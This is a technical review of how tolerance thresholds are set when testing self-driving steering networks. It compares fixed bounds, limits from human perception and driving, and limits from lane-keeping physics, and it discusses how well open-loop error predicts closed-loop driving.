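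A tester can avoid the problem by driving a car round a bend of known radius and comparing the recorded value with the angle calculated from the geometry. With an existing dataset, the car's recorded speed and path would serve the same purpose.

### DeepRoad's four fixed bounds

*DeepRoad* compares the network's steering angles on the original and changed images, so it needs no human labels. It counts an inconsistency when the two angles differ by more than a fixed bound, and reports results for bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees.

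| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The preprint and conference versions of *DeepRoad* contain the same table. The preprint explains that it allows a bound because a small change in steering may still be safe, and it cites DeepTest as its precedent. The conference version leaves this out. Neither version explains why the bounds start at 10 degrees or why a 10-degree change would be safe.

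They also don't specify which steering angle they mean. If it were the road-wheel angle, which Tian and colleagues limit to 25 degrees either way, a change of more than 40 degrees would mean steering at least 15 degrees one way on the original image and at least 15 degrees the other way on the changed one. Autumn's change exceeded 40 degrees on more than 10,000 snow images, which can't all have shown such sharp bends. Either its outputs went far beyond the car's limits or the bounds refer to the steering wheel. Turning the steering wheel 10 degrees turns the road wheels about 0.7 degrees, which is a much more reasonable tolerance.

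Autumn's results in rain are also strange because the count is 5,279 at every bound, which means no image changed the steering by between 10 and 40 degrees. Gradually worsening vision would probably produce some changes in that range, so this looks more like a breakdown in part of the system.

*DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use earlier images. But according to Oinar and Kim, Autumn's input is a weighted average of optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames. *DeepRoad* adds weather to each image separately, so the texture of the rain or snow may change from frame to frame in ways that real weather doesn't. These changes could appear as motion in Autumn's input. If so, the image generator may have caused most of the 5,279 inconsistencies, and no choice of bound would correct for that.

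### How 10 degrees became 1.39

Deng and colleagues took their steering threshold from *DeepRoad*. They assumed that its 10 degrees referred to a steering wheel with a range of 180 degrees either way, while their own networks predicted road-wheel angles of up to 25 degrees. They therefore scaled the threshold down:

10 / (180/25) = 1.39 degrees

This contradicts the conversion they used for their training data, where they divided steering-wheel angles by 14.4, so that a full turn of 360 degrees became 25 degrees at the road wheels. By that ratio, 10 degrees at the steering wheel is 0.69 degrees at the road wheels. The calculation above matches half a turn to 25 degrees, which doubles the threshold to 1.39 degrees, the equivalent of *DeepRoad*'s 20-degree bound.

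The threshold is also well below the networks' average steering error, which was between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees. A network can therefore violate the relation by steering more accurately on the changed image than on the original. Suppose the human steered 4 degrees, and the network steers 1 degree on the original image and 3 degrees on the changed one. Its error falls from 3 degrees to 1, but the 2-degree change counts as a violation.

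The 1.39-degree tolerance isn't too strict just because it is smaller than the networks' average errors, since consistency and accuracy are different properties. Epoch's steering was wrong by 2.68 degrees on average, yet removing the lane lines never changed it by more than 1.39 degrees. DeepTest's rule would have been far looser, giving these networks bands of at least 5.9 degrees around the human's angle at λ = 5, because an RMSE is never smaller than the average absolute error.

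Deng and colleagues write that a larger threshold makes little difference to their results. This is true for Epoch and Resnet101, which had few steering violations to begin with, but not for VGG16:

| Change | Network | "0" | "10%" | "20%" | "30%" | "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane lines removed | VGG16 | 51.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | VGG16 | 67.9% | 42.4% | 25.8% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
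| Buildings replaced with trees | Epoch | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | Resnet101 | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It is unclear what the paper's column names mean for steering. The results under "10%" are identical to those for 1.39 degrees, so the percentages may stand for multiples of that threshold. The "0" column almost certainly doesn't mean exact equality, because Resnet101 had only one violation there among the 476 images without lane lines, and a network is very unlikely to give exactly the same output for 475 pairs of visibly different images.

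### Thresholds in later tools

Later studies have used several other methods, which the table sets beside the earlier ones.

| Study | What it compares | How it sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 2017 | Output on changed image and human's angle | Multiple of the network's own error |
| *DeepRoad*, 2018 | Outputs on original and changed images | Fixed at 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees |
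| Deng and colleagues, 2020 | Outputs on original and changed images | *DeepRoad*'s 10 degrees, rescaled to 1.39 |
| Luu and colleagues, 2022 | Outputs on original and changed images | Fixed at 0.08 or 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Ayerdi and colleagues, 2023 | Outputs on original and changed images, smoothed over ten frames | Differences measured on normal laps |
| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Speeds on original and changed images | Spread between the predictions of six models |

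Like DeepTest, Ayerdi and colleagues' method uses the network's ordinary behaviour as the standard, but it doesn't need human labels. It has the same drawback as DeepTest for comparing two networks, because a network that is erratic on normal laps gets a wider limit. Liang and colleagues' method uses one limit for all the models, although that limit depends on which models are chosen.

A tester can also set how long a difference must last before it counts as a failure. *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018) counts a failure only when ten predictions in a row, covering one second, differ from the human's steering by more than 5 degrees. This is an accuracy test, but a metamorphic relation could use the same rule. The rule would ignore a jump in a single frame, which hardly moves the car, but still detect a lasting change. The tester would then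 have to justify the duration as well as the angle.

The simplest way to fix DeepTest's rule is to use one band for every network. A tester could calculate it from the error of a reference network and apply it to the difference between each network's outputs on the original and changed images. Bad networks would no longer get wider bands, and the test would not need labels for new images. But the reference network's error reflects only what current networks can do, so if they are all poor, the band will be too wide, and the tester will not be able to tell from the calculation.

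### Whether rankings survive a change of threshold

An arbitrary threshold does less harm if changing it doesn't change how the networks rank. In *DeepRoad*'s results, the ranking is the same at all four bounds, in both snow and rain, with Autumn having the most inconsistencies and Rwightman the fewest. The size of the difference does change with the bound, however. In rain, Chauffeur has only 8% more inconsistencies than Rwightman at 10 degrees but four times as many at 30 degrees.

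The bound also affects which weather looks worse. Rwightman has about twice as many inconsistencies in rain as in snow at 10 degrees, but fewer in rain at 20 degrees and above. A developer using these counts to decide which weather needs more training data would choose rain at the 10-degree bound and snow at the higher bounds.

In Luu and colleagues' experiment with coloured cars, the models' ranking changed with the tolerance. Autumn had the fewest violations when any difference counted as one, but Rambo had the fewest with a tolerance band of 0.08. This is a rather extreme test because it compares a usable band with exact equality.

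Deng and colleagues' results for speed show a smaller reversal. VGG16 had fewer violations than Resnet101 on the pedestrian and sign rules at required slowdowns of zero to 30%, but more at 40% and 50%. (Their sensitivity table gives VGG16's rate for the pedestrian rule with no minimum slowdown as 86.47%, which should be 8.65%.) At 40%, the two networks differed by one pedestrian image and four sign images, so the reversal has little practical importance. For the rule about driving more slowly at night, the networks' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 42 when the required slowdown rose from zero to 10%.

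DeepTest reports separate counts for each network only at λ = 5, so it is unclear whether its rankings would hold at other values of λ. Its rankings could be less stable than the others, since raising λ widens each network's band by a different number of degrees.

Testers can avoid relying on a single threshold by publishing the distribution of changes. For each network, they plot the share of images on which the steering angle changes by more than 0.1 degrees, 0.2 degrees and so on. If one network's curve is below another's everywhere, that network ranks better at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold, and the tester needs a reason independent of the network for choosing one.

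## Tolerances set from human perception and human driving

Testers have used human perception and human driving as standards that don't depend on the network under test. They can add fog or blur only up to the point where people still recognize what an image shows, and exclude images beyond it. They can also pass a response only if the steering or path changes no more than it varies among competent drivers.

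### Changes that people can see through

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change which doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect a machine's. To apply it, they needed to measure how much an image has visibly changed. Filter strength is a poor measure, because the same increase in brightness makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but hides them in a pale one.

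They combined two existing measures of image quality. One estimates whether people would notice the change at all. The other, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), is 1 if the altered image is as good as the original, less than 1 if it is worse and more than 1 if it is better. The visual change Δ is then

Δ = 0 if people wouldn't notice the change or if it improves the image

Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

The scale suits changes such as blur, noise and brightness, but not mirroring an image or adding a pedestrian, which don't reduce image quality.

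About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each and five people per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and looked separately for the points where accuracy and consistency (the share of answers that stayed the same after the change) dropped significantly.

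| Change | Δ at which accuracy drops | Δ at which consistency drops |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These limits are for photographs from the ImageNet collection. For the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, the accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a tester with a dashboard camera would have to repeat the experiment on road scenes. The limits could also depend on the number of participants. An experiment with few participants can't detect a small drop in human accuracy, so it would set a wider range and give the network a harder test. The effect seems minor here, because the curves changed little when Hu and colleagues used only 60% of the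 images.

Limits based on human perception improve on arbitrary ones. Two standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, apply each change at five preset strengths. On ImageNet pictures, these presets include brightness changes too strong for people to recognize what is shown, but omit some noise levels at which people still can.

### Checking networks against the human range

Hu and colleagues define two requirements for a network:

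- **Correctness-preservation:** within the accuracy limit, the network must be right at least as often on altered images as on the originals. This requires correct labels.
- **Prediction-preservation:** within the consistency limit, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under barely visible changes. This is an invariance relation applied to an average, and it needs no labels.

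Both requirements compare the network's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. In one of the paper's small examples, a network that is right on a third of the originals and a third of the altered images satisfies correctness-preservation. People determine the range of images, but the standard is still the network's own performance, much as in DeepTest.

To check a network, Hu and colleagues draw many random batches of images and estimate the drop in performance, d, and its standard deviation, σ. The network passes with 95% confidence if

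d + 1.645σ ≤ 0

They tested 13 image classifiers this way, and none satisfied the requirements. They find this unsurprising, since nobody had trained the networks on the full human range.

The rule is also very hard to satisfy. A network that does equally well on both sets of images has d = 0 and fails, because σ is positive. With noise added, the classifier ResNet50 had a drop of 0.45 percentage points and a σ of 0.61 points. At that σ, it would have needed to do a full point better on the noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.53% of the originals.

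The estimated drops in accuracy are more informative than the verdicts. The networks lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 points on ImageNet pictures. Losses were larger on CIFAR-10, reaching 8 points for one network when the contrast changed.

Hu and colleagues also report that prediction-preservation exposed two networks that were accurate but inconsistent. The evidence for this is weak. One network fell short by 0.1 points, which is well within the uncertainty. The figures for the other can't be right. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.6%. Because there are only two possible answers, it can have changed at most about 4% of its predictions, but the table gives more than 6%, probably because two networks' entries were swapped.

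### From recognising cars to steering

The experiment involved recognising cars, not driving. Hu and colleagues left object detection to future work, and no extension to detection or steering appears to have followed, though one may exist.

A tester could adapt the method by showing people foggy road scenes and asking which way the road bends. This would give a principled limit on how much fog to add, but it wouldn't determine how far the steering may change or justify driving at the same speed in fog. The limit might also be too strict, because a driver watches a moving scene for much longer than a fifth of a second.

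A relation based on human recognition can be false if the machine sees better than people do. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian in a dark image where people see nobody. Darkening the image slightly more doesn't change the people's answer, but it may remove the last trace of the pedestrian. A change in the network's output would then be justified, but the test would report a violation. A test that stops at the limit of human sight can also miss capabilities. For example, it wouldn't check whether a car with radar can detect a vehicle through fog that people can't see through.

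### What people count as good driving

To set a tolerance on the output, a tester has to know which deviations make driving worse. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers, including studies of drowsiness and distraction. They kept 26 that applied to a car alone on a simulated road.

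Jahangirova and colleagues recorded NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network driving three tracks in the Udacity simulator, both in its normal state and after they had deliberately damaged it. Then 63 licensed drivers rated clips of 10 to 15 seconds on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters agreed only modestly, as Deng and colleagues' crowd workers had. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.2 and 0.4 on most of the questionnaires. Jahangirova and colleagues therefore used each clip's average rating. They had 96 usable clips.

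Of the 26 measures, 25 correlated significantly with the ratings on at least one track, but only 13 did so over all three tracks together. Three of them show how much the measures differed:

| Measure | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Spread of the steering angle | −0.67 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
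| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

On every track, people gave lower ratings to cars that were far from the centre. Large steering angles were associated with low ratings on one track and high ratings on another. This suggests that people judge a drive mainly by the car's position, which is a problem for tests that compare steering angles.

### Turning the measures into pass limits

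Jahangirova and colleagues took the limits from the undamaged DAVE-2's driving, not from the raters. The limit for each measure was the worst value that the network reached on any stretch of the lake track. This is the tightest limit that raises no false alarms on that network. If the car strayed at most 0.5 m on one stretch and 0.9 m on another, the limit would be 0.9 m.

They also tried accepting false alarms on up to three of the 28 stretches, which allows tighter limits. In the example, accepting an alarm on the second stretch would lower the limit to 0.5 m. They used a solver to select the stretches where false alarms would be accepted, so that the limits caught as many faults as possible in damaged copies of DAVE-2.

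They then applied the limits to a different network, Chauffeur, and to 33 damaged versions of it that neither crashed nor crossed a line. Some of the results were:

| Measures used | False alarms accepted on DAVE-2 | Damaged versions caught | False alarms on undamaged Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 28 stretches |
| 2 | 3 | 33 of 33 | 2 of 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 33 of 33 | 7 of 28 |
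| 6 | 3 | 33 of 33 | 12 of 28 |
| 7 | 1 | 24 of 33 | 0 of 28 |

Jahangirova and colleagues highlight the second row, where two measures caught every damaged version with a false alarm rate of 7%. They counted a damaged version as caught if it raised an alarm on at least one stretch, but by that rule the undamaged Chauffeur, which raised alarms on two stretches, would also count as faulty. Only the settings with no false alarms separate good networks from damaged ones, and the best of those settings caught 24 of the 33 damaged versions.

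A tester also couldn't have known in advance which setting to choose. With three accepted false alarms, six measures produced 12 false alarms on Chauffeur, while seven measures produced two.

Human judgement had little influence on the final limits. The researchers chose measures by how much independent variation each one captured. The average distance from the centre matched the human ratings best but ranked second to last on that criterion, and none of the oracles in the table includes it. The tolerance is a reference network's worst normal behaviour on measures that people helped to check. Jahangirova presented the study in a March 2025 keynote, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*.

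### Do people agree with the simulator's verdict?

Many simulator tests use a simpler limit and pass the car if it stays in its lane. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2023), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues had 50 people rate the safety of such tests in two simulators, on a screen and through a virtual reality headset.

People generally agreed with the limit, rating passing tests as safer than failing ones. When the researchers added obstacles, people rated failing tests as much less safe, but their ratings of passing tests didn't change detectably. Under a lane limit, a car that leaves the lane fails whether it runs onto empty grass or into an obstacle. The limit also doesn't account for anything that happens inside the lane, so in one of Birchler and colleagues' examples, a car passes the test while driving through a red light.

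The ratings depended on more than the driving. People felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, although the software still did the steering. They may have chosen better speeds, or they may just have found control reassuring. Only the first would make the car safer. Ratings like these are good for finding what a limit leaves out, but they are too sensitive to circumstances to set its width.

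### How much drivers vary

Measurements of real driving don't depend on opinion. The most common is the standard deviation of lane position, which is how much a car weaves around its average position in the lane. *Driving performance and neurocognitive skills of long‐term users of sedating antidepressants* (Van der Sluiszen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2020) measured it on Dutch motorways, where people drove for an hour at 95 km/h with an instructor beside them. Healthy drivers averaged 17.8 cm. *Typical Values for Driving Performance* (Green, Cullinane and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 36 earlier studies and found about 18 cm on roads and 23 cm in simulators.

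Green and colleagues also report that the steering-wheel angle in normal driving had a standard deviation of 1.44 degrees, though this is an average of only five values. With a steering ratio of 15, this is equivalent to about 0.1 degrees at the road wheels.

This can be turned into a tolerance band. Suppose a driver covers the same straight road twice, and the steering at any given point varies independently on each run, following a bell curve. The difference between the two runs then has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and 95% of differences fall within

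1.96 × √2 × 1.44 = 4.0 degrees

at the steering wheel, or 0.27 degrees at the road wheels. Deng and colleagues' band of 1.39 degrees is five times as wide. Even 0.27 degrees is probably an overestimate of how much drivers vary, since some of the measured spread comes from following bends in the road.

The band may still be too wide as a safety limit, though. Drivers constantly correct their steering, so a deviation of 0.27 degrees normally lasts only a moment, but a network's response to fog may last as long as the fog. At 95 km/h, an ordinary car with a steady error of 0.27 degrees would move about a metre sideways in two seconds, enough to leave a typical lane.

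### A tolerance from lane position

The same calculation for lane position gives 1.96 × √2 × 17.8 cm, or about 49 cm. For models that output a planned path, a tester could require the paths in clear air and in fog to stay within 49 cm of each other.

Studies of drivers who have drunk alcohol can show whether such a band detects bad driving. According to van der Sluiszen and colleagues, a blood alcohol level of 0.5 mg/ml increases the standard deviation of lane position by an average of 2.5 cm. *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine* gives almost the same figure, 2.4 cm, and links it to a significantly higher risk of accidents. If an average driver's standard deviation rises from 17.8 to 20.3 cm, 91% of the differences between two runs still fall within 49 cm, compared with 95% when the driver is sober. A test that compares single moments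 would therefore hardly detect the effect of alcohol.

Comparing the spread over whole drives works better. A tester could have the model drive the same simulated road in clear air and in fog, and require its standard deviation of lane position to rise by no more than 2.5 cm. Van der Sluiszen and colleagues used this figure to judge the effects of medicines. In people who had taken sedating antidepressants for less than three years, the standard deviation was 2.05 cm higher than in healthy drivers, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 4.00 cm. Because the interval lay above zero and included 2.5 cm, the researchers classed the impairment as clinically relevant.

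This tolerance is the best justified of those based on people because it is linked to accidents, but the link may not hold for machines. Alcohol also slows a driver's reactions and impairs judgement, so weaving is partly a symptom of the impairment that causes the crashes. A network whose spread rose from 5 cm to 8 cm would fail the test while still weaving less than half as much as a sober human. The test would also pass a network that drove steadily 80 cm from the lane centre, because the standard deviation ignores a constant offset.

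### Typical drivers and safe drivers

Competent drivers vary widely in how much they weave, so a test that only required a network to stay within their range would allow large changes. In their calculations, van der Sluiszen and colleagues assume that drivers' individual figures for weaving have a standard deviation of 4.3 cm. A healthy driver two standard deviations above the average therefore has a spread of 26.4 cm. That is 8.6 cm above the average, a difference more than three times the effect of the alcohol. If a network started at the human average, its spread could increase by 8.6 cm in fog and it would still pass.

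The range also depends on where researchers measure it. *How standard deviation of lane position is affected by driving environment* (Brown, Milavetz and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,719 people in 38 simulator studies. The spread in lane position varied with the speed limit, the number of lanes, the traffic and the driver's age. It was also about 2 cm larger in a full-motion simulator than in a small fixed one, nearly as large a difference as the alcohol produced. A figure from one simulator is therefore a poor absolute limit in another. The increase from clear air to fog within the same simulator is a safer basis for a limit, because much of the difference between simulators cancels out.

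Measuring people in bad weather doesn't solve the problem, because they may drive badly in it. Drivers keep to their lanes less steadily in fog, so a tolerance band based on their driving would be wider in conditions that leave less time to correct a mistake. They may also follow more closely. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* cites an experiment by Broughton and colleagues in which the average distance to the car ahead fell by 19% in light fog and 33% in dense fog. Some of this could be harmless, since a slower car needs less room. But a tester who took the permitted gap from these drivers would pass a car that cut its following distance by a third in dense fog, even if it hadn't slowed down.

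## Tolerances set from what keeps the car in its lane

A tester can use the room on either side of a car in its lane to calculate how large a steering error has to be, and how long it has to last, for the car to reach the edge of the lane. The resulting tolerance doesn't depend on the network's usual error or on how people drive.

### How far a steering error moves the car

Suppose a car is in the middle of a straight lane and its road wheels point δ radians away from straight ahead.

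1. The car follows a circle of radius L/δ, where L is the wheelbase.
2. On that circle, its sideways acceleration is v²δ/L, where v is its speed.
3. After t seconds, it has therefore moved sideways by

y = v²δt² / (2L)

The formula holds for small angles. It also works on a bend if δ is the difference from the correct angle.

A lane 3.5 m wide leaves 0.85 m on each side of a car 1.8 m wide. If the car has a wheelbase of 2.8 m and travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a steady steering error of 1 degree uses up this margin in about 0.8 seconds. If the same error lasts for a single video frame of 0.05 seconds, the car moves 3 mm sideways in that time.

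Solving for δ gives the largest error that keeps the car within a margin m:

δ = 2Lm / (v²t²)

The allowed error shrinks with the square of the speed and with the square of the duration.

| Speed | Error lasts 0.5 s | Error lasts 1 s | Error lasts 2 s | 1 s, with understeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 11° | 2.7° | 0.7° | 3.2° |
| 72 km/h | 2.7° | 0.7° | 0.2° | 1.2° |
| 108 km/h | 1.2° | 0.3° | 0.1° | 0.8° |

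The last column allows for an understeer gradient of 3 degrees per g, as in the earlier cornering example. At high speed, such a car turns less for a given wheel angle, so larger errors are acceptable, and the limit falls more slowly than the inverse square of the speed.

In another way the formula is too generous, because a steering error also turns the car, which still points the wrong way after the wheels return to the correct angle. At 72 km/h, a 1-degree error in a single frame leaves the car pointing about 0.36 degrees off course. It then drifts 12 cm sideways every second and reaches the lane line after about seven seconds unless the model steers back. If the error lasts 0.8 seconds, the car is moving sideways at 2 m/s by the end, and straightening the wheels won't keep it in the lane. Steering 1 degree the other way straightens the car, but takes as long as the error lasted and moves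 the car just as far sideways again, so the model has to start correcting within about 0.6 seconds to keep the car in its lane.

The margin also holds only if the car starts in the centre of the lane. A car that starts 0.35 m to one side has 0.5 m left on that side, which reduces the allowed error by about 40%.

A band in degrees therefore also needs a speed and a duration. If *DeepRoad*'s 10-degree bound refers to the steering wheel, for example, it is about 0.7 degrees at the road wheels. By the simple formula, a car with that error stays in its lane for about a second at 72 km/h and 0.6 seconds at 130 km/h.

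### Where 2.5 degrees came from

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq and colleagues set a limit of 2.5 degrees on the average open-loop error, one of the few limits based on how far the car would drift. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h, a safe departure of one metre and a duration of 2.7 seconds, which they took from research on how quickly drivers brake.

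Ul Haq and colleagues don't show their calculation, but the figures match a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. It covers 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds and ends up 0.98 m to one side. However, they read the data to mean that the networks predict the angle of the wheels. Wheels held 2.5 degrees off keep turning the car, so over the same distance it would end up about 3.9 m to one side if its wheelbase is 2.8 m. A limit of about 0.6 degrees would keep the drift to one metre.

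### What steering back changes

The formula assumes that the error is never corrected. In closed loop, the model's input shows that the car is off centre, so the model may steer back.

Suppose fog adds a constant steering error of 1 degree to the right, and the model steers 2 degrees to the left for every metre the car is to the right of the centre. Once the car has drifted half a metre, the correction cancels the error, and the car settles there, still inside its lane. If the model steered back by only 1 degree per metre, the car would settle a metre off centre, which is over the line.

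Both models can have the same error on recorded images, because a human driver kept the car near the centre of the lane in nearly all of them. Testing on these images reveals little about how strongly a model steers back to the centre after the car drifts, so average open-loop error should be a poor guide to closed-loop driving.

### How well open-loop error predicts driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. They varied the training data, network depth and training method, and tested each network at several stages of training. The networks then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather they had not trained on, while an automated expert controlled the speed. Codevilla and colleagues compared the share of trips completed with several measures of error on recorded images. The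 correlations below leave out the half of the networks that did worst on the open-loop measure.

| Open-loop measure | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| The same, on drives with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| The same, with two side-facing cameras added | 0.77 |
| Average absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
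| Share of images with an error above a set fraction of the correct angle | 0.64 |

Two of the networks had the same mean squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

The side-facing cameras improved the prediction most. They pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. A network's error on these images therefore partly measures how well it steers back. A metamorphic tester can apply the same idea by adding fog to side-camera images. A model that steers back half as strongly in fog may still steer straight ahead on every centred image of a straight road, and so pass an invariance test on those images however narrow the tolerance.

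A result from Codevilla and colleagues seems to contradict the lane calculation, but their experiment is a weak test of it. They expected errors to matter more at higher speeds and when they persisted, but weighting the errors by speed, or adding them up over time, did not improve the correlation. Their simulated expert drove at a constant 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down for turns, so weighting by speed reduced the influence of turns, where the network they examined most closely usually crashed. Also, adding up steering error times speed measures how far the car has turned off course, while its sideways position depends on a second sum over time.

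Their expectation is physically sound. At 72 km/h and 20 frames a second, a constant error of 1 degree moves the car 1.25 m in a second. Errors that vary independently from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, typically move it about 0.3 m in the same time.

### Errors averaged over a whole drive

In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues repeated their 2019 comparison of open-loop and closed-loop testing with 90 simulated drives and a third Udacity network, Komanda. The open-loop and closed-loop verdicts differed on 46% of drives for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Only two drives failed in open loop but narrowly passed in closed loop, and in both the car would probably have strayed further on a longer road.

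They also looked for conditions under which the less resource-intensive open-loop test would be enough. Their best rule, for Chauffeur on straight roads with a paved surface beside them, correctly predicted agreement between the two tests 71% of the time. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed about Autumn in about 95% of cases.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the 2.5-degree limit. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it would not change their conclusion, but 1.25 degrees is still twice the limit that the wheel-angle calculation gives. A stricter limit would have failed more drives in open loop, though it could have failed some that were safe.

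A later replication of the 2019 study points to two other causes. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over the whole drive, so a long stretch of good driving could hide the few seconds before the car left its lane. They also took the correct steering from an autopilot that followed a different path and therefore saw different images. The replication used only the images just before each failure and took the correct steering from the most similar images in the training data. Open-loop and closed-loop results then mostly agreed, in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

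This is good evidence that steering errors usually build up before a failure. But those images came from closed-loop drives, and choosing the right ones requires knowing when the car failed. A tester with only a recording of a human driver has neither closed-loop images nor a time of failure.

### Newer driving models

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a more modern driving model on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. It scored closed-loop driving by distance completed, with penalties for collisions and other violations. The last two measures in the table of Codevilla and colleagues' results had weaker correlations here, at 0.22 and 0.56.

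A measure that gives more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. On longer outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, however, the plain average error predicted the driving score better.

For models that plan a path, too, a smaller error doesn't always mean better driving. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, the planner VAD had the smallest open-loop path error, but UniAD drove best. A very poor planner had the largest error and drove worst, so path error can still identify some bad models. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation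 between path error and driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in their table give about −0.14, and seven planners are too few for either value to mean much.

They found a much stronger rank correlation, 0.90 across eight planners, for a score from the benchmark NAVSIM. NAVSIM simulates the planned path for four seconds against recorded traffic and checks whether the car collides, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Like the lane calculation, it therefore scores where the car would go instead of how closely it copies a human. Progress had the strongest correlation of any single component, at 0.83, partly because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving. The correlation was 0.71 for staying in the drivable area and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Aich and colleagues also tested a NAVSIM score in their CARLA experiment, where it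 did worse than their uncertainty measure.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests use situations the human driver got into, often penalise a different but equally good path, and leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller and the simulator. An invariance relation avoids the second problem because it doesn't compare the model with a human, but the other three still apply.

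These studies all measured error against a human or an expert, while a metamorphic test compares two outputs. The closest evidence on differences between outputs comes from the monitoring system of Ayerdi and colleagues, which often raised an alarm before a faulty network left the track. Their smoothed alarm score uses the size of each difference but not its sign, so a difference that alternates between left and right counts as much as a steady one of the same size, although it moves the car far less. A tester interested in lane position should add up the signed differences instead.

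### Starting from the safety requirement

The lane calculation starts with an error and finds where the car goes. Sayan Mitra, Chiao Hsieh, Angello Astorga and colleagues developed a formal method that starts instead with a set of safe positions and calculates how wrong the car's perception can be without the car leaving that set. They call the result a perception contract.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a contract assigns each true state of the car a set of outputs that the perception module may give. The module's real outputs must fall within these sets, at least in some range of environments, and the car must stay safe whichever outputs from these sets its controller receives.

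A simplified example shows the calculation. A car is y metres from the lane centre, and its perception is wrong by e metres, so it reports y + e. At each step, the controller moves the car half of the reported distance back towards the centre, while wind and bumps push it sideways by up to 0.1 m. The new position is

y′ = y − ½(y + e) + d, where |d| ≤ 0.1

The car must stay within 0.85 m of the centre. The worst case is a car at the edge of this range with both the error and the wind pushing it outwards. If E is the largest error, the requirement is

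½(0.85) + ½E + 0.1 ≤ 0.85

so E can be at most 0.65 m. A car that starts in the centre can tolerate an error of 1.5 m for one step, which is why a contract gives each state its own set of outputs.

Researchers have built such contracts from data for camera-based lane keeping and used them to prove that the car stays in its lane. The proof applies only when the perception module satisfies the contract, and testing a finite set of images can't guarantee that it will do so for every image the car's camera captures.

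Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their algorithm refines the contract using data and the safety requirement, and identifies the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely. It also found conditions that could break the guarantee, such as a sun low on the horizon. A metamorphic tester could use such results to decide which lighting changes to test.

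*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a variant that estimates the likely error from the perception module's output while the system is running, so the controller can allow for it.

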